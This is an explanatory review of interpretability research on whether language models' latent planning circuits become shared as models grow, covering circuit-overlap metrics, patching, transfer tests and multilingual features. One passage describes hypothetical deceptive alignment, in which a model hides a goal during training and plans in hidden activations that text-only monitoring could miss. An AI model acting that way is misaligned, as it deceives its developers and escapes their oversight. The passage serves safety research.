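# Whether task-specific planning circuits merge into shared general machinery as neural networks grow

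## What it would mean for planning circuits to merge

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by analysing the computation inside it. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of internal parts that together cause one behaviour. Some of the circuits they have found in language models do a kind of planning, and the best-known case is rhyme. The network's activity already represents a word that will come later, and that activity affects the words in between.

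These planning circuits each serve a narrow task. As networks grow, the circuits might stay task-specific, or a single mechanism that plans for many tasks might replace them. It is hard to find out which happens, partly because people use "sharing" to mean several different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one new token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication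 channel, which does no processing itself but which every layer reads from and writes to.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry information about the landmark forward to the word "in", where the model has to produce the next token. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input and adds a vector of its own to the stream. If $x$ is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes

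$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so a word the model has not yet written can influence the words before it only if the activity at earlier positions already represents that word.

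Because the contributions are summed, an early component can affect any later one directly, without passing through the layers in between. Researchers therefore represent the model as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow as edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. Whether two circuits overlap can depend on what counts as a node, since they can run through the same MLP block without sharing any neurons. The models in the study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons each.

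Designers build heads and MLP blocks into a model, but the concepts it works with are harder to locate, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is superposition. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activity, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one recognisable concept, such as "rabbit" or "end of a line of verse". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes heads and neurons, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

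### Finding features with transcoders

One way to find features is to train a second model alongside the first. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits with such a model, the transcoder. It learns to imitate a single MLP block, giving the same output for the same input. But it is much wider than the block, and its training penalises it for having many units active at once. In symbols,

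$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term grows when the imitation is poor, the second grows when too much of $z$ is active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Most entries are zero on any given text, so a person can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

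The payoff for circuit work is that the effect of one feature on a later one splits into two factors. Every feature has an encoder vector $e$, the direction in the stream that activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the stream when active. At a given token, feature $i$ contributes

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ does not; it is a fixed fact about the connection. To take made-up numbers, if an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later "say *an*" feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Follow the largest contributions back from the output and a circuit appears.

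These features are only as good as the imitation, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and that the rest vary more from one training run of the transcoder to the next. A feature that appears in two circuits might therefore not have appeared with a different transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from several AI organisations, also point out that a circuit traced this way describes the model's work on one prompt. Such a circuit can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general, which limits the method's use in looking for a general planner.

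### Testing a circuit by interfering with it

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. The crudest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many texts, and seeing which behaviour suffers. It is crude because activity carries many pieces of information at once. At the end of "The Colosseum is in", for example, it may encode that the text is English, that the subject is a particular landmark and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a part removes whatever it contributed to any of these.

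*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a more controlled method. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activity in one part of the model with the saved activity, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the answer points to parts that process the landmark or look up its location, rather than parts that handle English grammar.

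The direction of copying matters too. A prompt is clean if the model shows the behaviour on it and corrupted if it does not. Copying a part's activity from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different answers. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

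Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a particular result. For example, an experimenter might add a "rabbit" direction at the end of a line of verse and check whether the next line ends in "rabbit". If it does, the direction can control the output, but ablation or patching is needed to test whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

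### Planning for a word that has not come yet

A model can write out its plan, for example by listing the steps of a solution before carrying them out. In latent planning, the plan stays in the model's hidden activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning in a way that experiments can test, and gives a small example. If a model is prompted with "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". The model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". To choose "an" because "accountant" will follow, the model must already represent "accountant" internally.

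Their definition has two parts. In forward planning, the model internally represents a word or concept at least two tokens ahead, and this representation causes the model to produce that word or concept. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that fits. For example, the "accountant" representation must cause the model to produce "an" as well as "accountant".

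The backward half of this definition, which requires the model to work back from a goal to the words before it, is mainly what distinguishes planning. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital, so it hasn't worked back from the goal. Being able to read a future word off the model's activity is an even weaker test for planning. An observer could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model isn't planning.

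Choosing between "a" and "an" involves little planning, and a sceptic may suspect that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. A couplet is a richer case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise this line by writing whatever made sense and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. A model that planned would represent "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. In the forward part of the plan, that representation causes the final "rabbit". In the backward part, it helps produce "like a starving", so that "rabbit" fits the sentence. To distinguish planning from improvising, researchers can suppress "rabbit" at the line break and see whether the middle of the line changes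 along with its end.

### Four things "sharing" can mean

Suppose a model plans in both of these cases. What might the two circuits have in common?

The circuits might share features. A couplet about tax could also end on "accountant", and the same "accountant" feature could then be active in both the couplet and the sentence about financial records. That would show that the model has one representation of accountants, which we would hope for from any model that represents meaning decently. It would not show how each circuit arrives at the word or what the circuit does with it afterwards.

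A shared subroutine is larger, a piece of circuitry that does the same smaller job in both tasks. Two planning circuits can share one and still be separate. For example, the model must write "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "starving", and the parts that use the sound of the coming word to choose the article could be the same in both tasks. Ablating those parts would make both articles unreliable, but the couplet could still end on its rhyme because the parts that chose "rabbit" and steered the line towards it would be intact.

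Circuits can also share a motif, meaning that different parts of the network carry out the same pattern of computation. In both examples, a goal word becomes active, promotes the words that lead up to it, and finally promotes itself. Diagrams of the two circuits could look identical even if the circuits had no neuron or attention head in common, much as two programs can each contain their own copy of a sorting routine. Switching off one circuit would then leave the other running. This kind of sharing is the easiest to overinterpret, because Hanna and Ameisen's definition describes a circuit's general outline, so any two circuits that satisfy it will look alike at that level.

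A shared planner is a single set of components that plans for both tasks, working backward from the goal whether it is "accountant" or "rabbit". Ablating those components should impair the model's choice of article in one task and its build-up to the rhyme in the other. The model should still know that accountants keep financial records and that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". If it lost that knowledge too, the ablation probably hit a general-purpose component that the model needs for nearly everything.

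A common measure of how much two circuits share is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts they have in common divided by the number found in either. If one circuit has 40 features and another has 60, and 20 are in both, the overlap is 20/80, or 0.25. A pure motif would score zero, but any of the other three could score 0.25, because Jaccard overlap doesn't measure what the shared parts do.

Planning circuits merge when one shared circuit replaces several task-specific ones, so showing a merger requires comparing networks of different sizes or one network at different times. Finding a shared planner in a large model would not be enough, because that model may never have had separate circuits. The word "merge" is also a little misleading when applied to scale. Circuits could literally merge only during the training of a single network, and developers usually train a large model from scratch instead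 of growing it out of a smaller one. Across sizes, merging would mean that smaller models have separate circuits and larger ones have a shared circuit.

### How wide a range of goals

A shared planner may still be quite limited in what it can plan for. The most general kind is retargetable search, which takes a goal as an input and produces a plan for it. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) gives route-finding as an example, since the same algorithm that finds a way from Los Angeles to Seattle will find one to Sacramento if someone changes the destination. In johnswentworth's account, even "general-purpose" search only has to handle a broad range of problems, not all of them.

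The number of tasks that use a planning circuit is separate from the range of goals the circuit accepts. A circuit used only for couplets might accept any rhyme word as its target, which would make it retargetable within verse but useless elsewhere. A planner shared by couplets, articles and verb endings might accept any single word as its target but be unable to accept a goal like "win this chess game" or "get the reader to agree". That circuit would be a shared planner, but it would fall well short of retargetable search over arbitrary goals.

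The question comes up in the debate on deceptive alignment because that range is so wide. A deceptively aligned model is a hypothetical one that has a different goal from the one its developers intended, and behaves well during training because doing so serves that hidden goal. Such a model would have to plan, and if it planned in its hidden activity, people who monitor only its written text could miss it. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study latent planning. A planner that accepts any goal could serve a hidden goal with the same machinery it uses for rhymes and program code. With a set of narrow planners, training would first have to build the hidden goal into one of them or produce a new circuit for it, since a circuit that can only plan rhymes cannot plan how to mislead an evaluator. None of this makes a hidden goal likely, and a general planner might even help overseers by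 giving them one place to find the goal and perhaps change it. johnswentworth lists retargeting the search process as a possible alignment strategy.

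## How overlap between circuits is measured, and how it can mislead

Researchers usually look for shared machinery by finding one circuit per task and counting the parts that the circuits have in common. This count is easy to get, but it can overstate sharing, because circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily in parts that the model needs for nearly everything. It can also understate sharing, since two circuits for the same task can do the same computation with very few parts in common.

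### From prompts to an overlap score

Measuring overlap starts with pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, as in activation patching. For addition, Li and Subramani paired sums such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =" with other sums in the same format. Patching requires a separate run for every part of the model, so 1,000 prompts would take more than a million runs per task in the largest model they studied.

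Attribution methods estimate the effect of patching instead, using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a part's activity changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference in activity between the two prompts gives a rough prediction of what patching would do. The most common version is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If part $c$ has activity $a_c(x)$ on the clean prompt and $a_c(x')$ on the corrupted one, its score is

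$$s_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L(z_k)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer and the $z_k$ are $m$ evenly spaced inputs on the line between the two prompts. The averaging is there because the gradient at any single point can be close to zero even for a part that matters a great deal. Li and Subramani used five points. They also ran relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference by a modified gradient, one that conserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

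A third method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), does not use gradients. It removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.

After scoring comes a cutoff. In their main analysis, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt, and a task's circuit then consisted of every part that made the cut on at least half of the prompts. The last step is to compare the circuits for two tasks, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard overlap:

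$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Some papers call the same quantity intersection over union.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

In a model with 1,000 components, two randomly chosen circuits of 100 components each would share about 10, because each component in one would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the other. Together they would cover about 190 components, so the overlap would be 10/190, or about 0.05.

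Now suppose that 60 of the 1,000 components serve every task. Both circuits include those 60, and each has 40 more from the remaining 940. On average, fewer than two of these additional components (40 × 40/940) are in both circuits. The circuits therefore share about 62 of the 138 components found in either one, an overlap of about 0.45. A reader who expected 0.05 would think the tasks were closely related, even though the 40 task-specific components in each circuit are as unrelated as before.

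Measured overlap also depends on the cutoff used to select each circuit. If each circuit is a random fraction $p$ of the model, the expected overlap is roughly $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.18 for the top 30%.

Real models can be further from the simple chance level than this example. Two of the models in Li and Subramani's study, both versions of Google's Gemma 2, each have 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and under EAP-IG an average of 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, whatever the task. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.85. The measured overlaps in these two models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for evaluating a Boolean expression and for working out which of two people received something were identical.

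### Overlap between tasks that have little in common

Several earlier studies took overlapping circuits as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani checked whether the overlap could come from parts that every task needs. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: the Boolean and gift-giving tasks, two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks.

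They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 fresh prompts per task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 69 on average. With a gap of only 1 point, there is little reason to call the first circuit an addition circuit. The measured gaps for component circuits were also small, averaging 0.7 points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP.

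Ablating any tenth of a network might break it, so Li and Subramani also ablated random components from outside each circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the EAP-IG circuits lowered accuracy more than ablating the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. So these components do matter, but to all the tasks. Under RelP the difference was only 11%. The control is weaker in the Gemma models, where the EAP-IG circuits include so many of the MLP blocks that too few remain outside for a proper match.

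In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which plausibly do general work such as retrieving stored knowledge. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they have no useful information to move. The other two attended to the task's subject matter, such as digits in a sum or names in a sentence. A head like that could be a reusable subroutine, but finding it in two planning circuits would be weak evidence that they plan in the same way.

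### Smaller parts, and a different problem

The result for individual neurons was nearly the opposite. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions, and the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP. This looks like much better evidence of task-specific machinery.

Neuron circuits vary greatly from one prompt to the next. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components that EAP-IG picked out on a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. A neuron-level "addition circuit" therefore leaves out most of the neurons that score highly on any particular sum. If two such circuits don't overlap, the tasks may use different mechanisms, or each circuit may contain only a small, unrepresentative part of its task's mechanism.

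In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of interpretable features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent. Feature circuits covered an average of 17.3% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the activity at one point in the model instead of imitating an MLP block.

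The gift-giving task shows that an averaged feature circuit can omit the features most important to the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across its prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating the top-scoring features of each individual prompt made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those identifying the right person vary by prompt. Similarly, an averaged circuit for couplets might include features for verse and line breaks, which every couplet uses, but omit the ones used to plan for "rabbit".

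The choice of attribution method matters at least as much as the choice of unit. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlaps from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same method, the same units and a similar cutoff.

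The contrast between components and neurons appeared under both attribution methods, and also when Li and Subramani replaced activity with its average instead of setting it to zero. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or any task with several steps, so it is unclear how far their figures apply to planning.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap can also mislead, and ablating parts doesn't always reveal the mistake. Testing transfer is a more direct check of whether the circuit found for one task can carry out another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used it to compare grammar with arithmetic in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*. To see whether a grammar circuit can do a sum, they ran the model on the sum, kept the normal activity on the grammar circuit's connections, and replaced the activity on every other connection with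 activity from a different sum. Only the list of connections comes from the grammar task, and all the activity comes from arithmetic prompts.

The result is a faithfulness score,

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. If $m$ is 6 for the intact model, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 4 with only the circuit left, then $F$ is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt.

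In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, Kisako and colleagues found that grammar and arithmetic circuits were largely separate by both overlap and transfer, but transfer showed the groupings among tasks more clearly. They suggest that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. Jaccard overlap would hide this because it counts important and marginal connections equally. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found the same discrepancy. Overlap showed no consistent region for grammar, and the little overlap they found was mainly in MLP blocks, but transfer showed that grammar circuits did resemble one another.

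Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which holds the task fixed. They studied copying, where the model sees a random sequence A B C D, some filler and then A B C again, and should continue with D. They took the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed set as a control. For each of these five conditions, they used ACDC to find a circuit three times, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

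In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band, extracted from different prompts, overlapped by only 0.39. The average overlap of 0.37 between circuits for different bands is therefore weak evidence that the circuits were specialised, although the circuits for rarer words were larger. In all five models, the difference between same-band and different-band pairs was small, from 0.013 to 0.032, though larger than chance would explain. The overlap between repeated extractions is a practical ceiling, just as the overlap between random picks is a floor, and in the largest model the ceiling was far below 1.

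Makou and colleagues then tested what the band-specific connections do. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added connections were specialized for rare words, they should have helped mostly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. At least 81% transferred in every model, and adding the same number of random connections had almost no effect.

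Patching supported the same conclusion. The researchers copied the activity at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band.

They attribute the difference to redundancy. When two routes can each carry the information, ACDC can discard either one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. The circuit diagrams therefore differ even though the model handles rare and common words in the same way.

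To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues built a case in which the mechanisms really differ. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the trained models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. In those six, the benefit of rule-specific connections did not transfer, with a ratio of −0.056. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, against 0.141 expected from their sizes alone.

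That positive control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the benefit transferring. The copying task still showed a slight same-band advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set activity to zero instead of replacing it with activity from another prompt, but zeroing damaged the larger models so badly that little accuracy was left to compare.

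A more important limitation for planning is that their method keeps or removes a connection at every position in the text at once. Two circuits could therefore use the same connection at different positions and still appear interchangeable. In rhyming, a model is planning rather than improvising if it selects the rhyme word at the line break instead of when it reaches the last word.

How strictly researchers isolate a circuit also affects transfer. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any one of them, so a circuit can appear able to do a second task because of connections that aren't part of it. Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the apparent accuracy of the common core by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model.

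### Comparing models of different sizes

These problems get worse when comparing models of different sizes. In the Pythia models, the share of a circuit's connections common to all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, while the share of the benefit that transferred rose from 81% to 97%. The drop in overlap is therefore not good evidence that larger models develop more specialised circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger models having more interchangeable routes for ACDC to choose from.

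Pooling the models also produced spurious patterns. Across all models, the share of common connections correlated at 0.96 with the fraction of the network that the circuit took up, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The strong correlation reflected differences between models, because those with proportionally larger circuits also had larger common cores. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection disappears or reverses within its groups. Makou and colleagues found it in 47 of the 80 pairs of structural and functional measures they compared.

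A model with more parameters doesn't always have more possible connections for a circuit to include. Pythia-1B has about 10,000, while Pythia-410M has about 81,000 because it has more layers and heads. A fair comparison across sizes would measure the overlap expected by chance, the overlap between repeated extractions and the transfer scores separately in each model before looking for a trend.

As a model trains, the measured overlap between tasks can also fall because circuits become less consistent within each task, even if the tasks have not become any more separate. Li and Subramani tracked the components that appeared on at least 95% of a task's prompts in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. These components made up 44% to 67% of each prompt's circuit early in training, but no more than 26% for most of the main training stage.

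### What ablation and transfer can establish

Cross-task ablation helps researchers avoid mistaking shared general-purpose components for machinery specific to two tasks. If the tasks do share such machinery, ablating the circuit for one should reduce performance on the other more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and composition. The experiment also needs to measure performance on an unrelated task. If that falls just as much, the overlap probably consists only of general-purpose components.

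Transfer tests whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another task, so it can reveal sharing between circuits that look different. It can also reveal sharing that ablation misses when the model has a backup route, because ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary. But a large circuit may pass a transfer test because it includes components that its own task doesn't need. Kisako and colleagues found that some circuits for spelling out a sum in words could also calculate it reasonably well. This apparent ability shrank when they used the smallest circuits that still met a set standard on their own task.

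Transfer also has to work in both directions to suggest that two circuits are the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared 136 pairs of circuits, each pair found on two variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. Overlap distinguished these groups poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

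A circuit found by pooling prompts from two tasks can handle both even if the tasks use separate mechanisms. From an equal mixture of addition and questions about which object is in which box, Rai and colleagues obtained a circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Just 28% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both single-task circuits, and nearly all the rest came from one or the other, so the method had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. A circuit found on a mixture of couplets and "a"/"an" sentences could likewise handle both without containing a shared planner.

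Both tests can distinguish a shared motif from shared parts, since transfer should fail when two circuits share only the motif. They are less useful for distinguishing a shared subroutine from a shared planner. Two tasks could pass both tests because their circuits find or copy words in the same way, even if only one task involves planning.

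## Features shared across languages, and the effect of model size

The claim that larger models share more of their machinery rests largely on experiments with translated sentences. A sentence and its translation have the same meaning but few words in common, so a feature that is active on both probably represents something about the meaning. In the best-known experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight Anthropic model that wrote the "rabbit" couplet, shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. Most later studies also found that models share features across languages, but their results differ on how much this depends on size.

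### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the circuit behind each answer. The three circuits had the same overall structure. Features for smallness became active at the word "small", features for antonyms became active at the end of the prompt, and together they activated features for largeness. In parallel, other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined whether the answer was in English, French or Chinese. Some of these language features respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language.

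The features for smallness, antonyms and largeness were mostly the same in all three languages, but each language had its own tracking features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. After Lindsey and colleagues removed features with little influence on the answer, only 10 appeared in all three circuits. The lower number is a better measure of shared circuitry, because a feature can be active without having much influence on the answer.

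They then swapped parts of the circuit, using synonym and heat features taken from English prompts. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated the synonym features, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. When they replaced the smallness features with the heat features, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning. So the operation, the word it applies to and the output language can each be changed separately, and the first two work the same way in all three languages.

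The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activity, six times the level in the original synonym prompt, although it began to work at about four times that level in every language. The circuit diagrams also leave out an important step, because the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the tracing method treats attention as fixed. English is also something like a default language, since the largeness features often promote English words directly, whereas French and Chinese words depend more on language-specific output features.

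### Overlap on translated paragraphs

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. To find out how common multilingual features are, they needed a measurement that did not depend on tracing a circuit.

The researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they listed the features active anywhere in the text. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the lists for two languages at each layer. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features, such as those for punctuation, will be active on almost any paragraph.

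Overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Those pairs don't share a script, so shared spellings can't explain the difference.

In a summary for general readers, Anthropic reported that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, and described this as shared circuitry increasing with scale. That description goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which counted active features and did not compare the connections between them. The claim about scale is also based on only two model sizes, and Anthropic did not name the smaller model. Two models can differ in training data as well as size. Each also needs its own transcoder, and part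 of the difference could come from how finely each transcoder divides up concepts.

A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that the feature overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. This could have weakened the original result, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to become active somewhere, so the overlap might reflect stray activity or features unrelated to meaning. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, and this representation might be similar in both languages.

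To separate these explanations, the note compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. First and last sentences have the same average length, so stray activity should affect both equally. The model's internal activity overlapped more on the last sentences than on the first, whereas in a control with unrelated texts it overlapped less. Both results fit the idea that this activity becomes more specific to the content as the model processes a paragraph, making it more similar to the activity on a translation and less similar to the activity on other texts. The note presents this as preliminary work, like what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

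### Grammar, and the mixture of languages in training

Languages differ in how they mark number, gender and tense, so grammar is a harder test of shared features than vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied 23 languages in two 8-billion-parameter models. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle-layer activations. They then used an attribution method to find the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier.

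For the same concept, the sets of most influential features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was in the set for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama 3, ablating every feature that appeared in the sets for at least two languages cut the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the quarter of those features shared by the most languages cut it to 64%, so this smaller group accounted for most of the effect.

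A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so Brinkmann and colleagues also steered single features while the model translated sentences. Activating one feature could often change, for example, the present tense to the past, usually without disturbing other grammatical concepts. Some concepts could not be changed with a single feature, and the steering strength had to be tuned for each concept and language.

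For most concepts, the overlap was similar in both models, even though more than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English and the developers of Aya 23 designed it for all 23 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues had suggested that a balanced mixture of languages might lead a model to learn separate features for each language and never merge them.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the effect of the mixture directly by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model saw no English at all. For each transcoder feature $f$, they calculated the proportion $p_l(f)$ of its active texts that came from language $l$, and scored the feature by the entropy

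$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f),$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture. The model without English had the same pattern, so languages can share features in the middle layers without English as a hub. A high score alone doesn't show that a feature represents shared meaning, because a feature for commas would also score close to 1. However, Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits for individual prompts and found groups of multilingual features in the middle of those circuits.

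Harrasse and colleagues found similar scores throughout their smallest models, which had only 4 layers. They take this as a sign that the pattern needs a minimum model size. They may be right, but the small models had 68 million parameters against 177 million for the others, had a third as many layers, and were trained on simple stories instead of web text. Any of these differences could be responsible.

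### Languages that move apart

The main contrary result comes from Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Basirat ran 1,000 sentences and their translations, in 21 languages, through two decoder-only models, the kind that writes text one token at a time. These were BLOOM, with 1.7 billion parameters, and mGPT, with 1.3 billion. At each layer, a small classifier tried to identify the language from the activity at a single token. The score was

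$$1 - \frac{H(\text{language} \mid \text{activity})}{H(\text{language})},$$

which is 0 if the activity gives no help and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. The score rose from layer to layer. Plots of BLOOM's activity showed languages overlapping in the lower layers and forming almost entirely separate clusters in the upper ones. Nouns, verbs and other word classes formed groups inside each language's cluster, and Basirat concluded that these models mainly develop a distinct feature space for each language.

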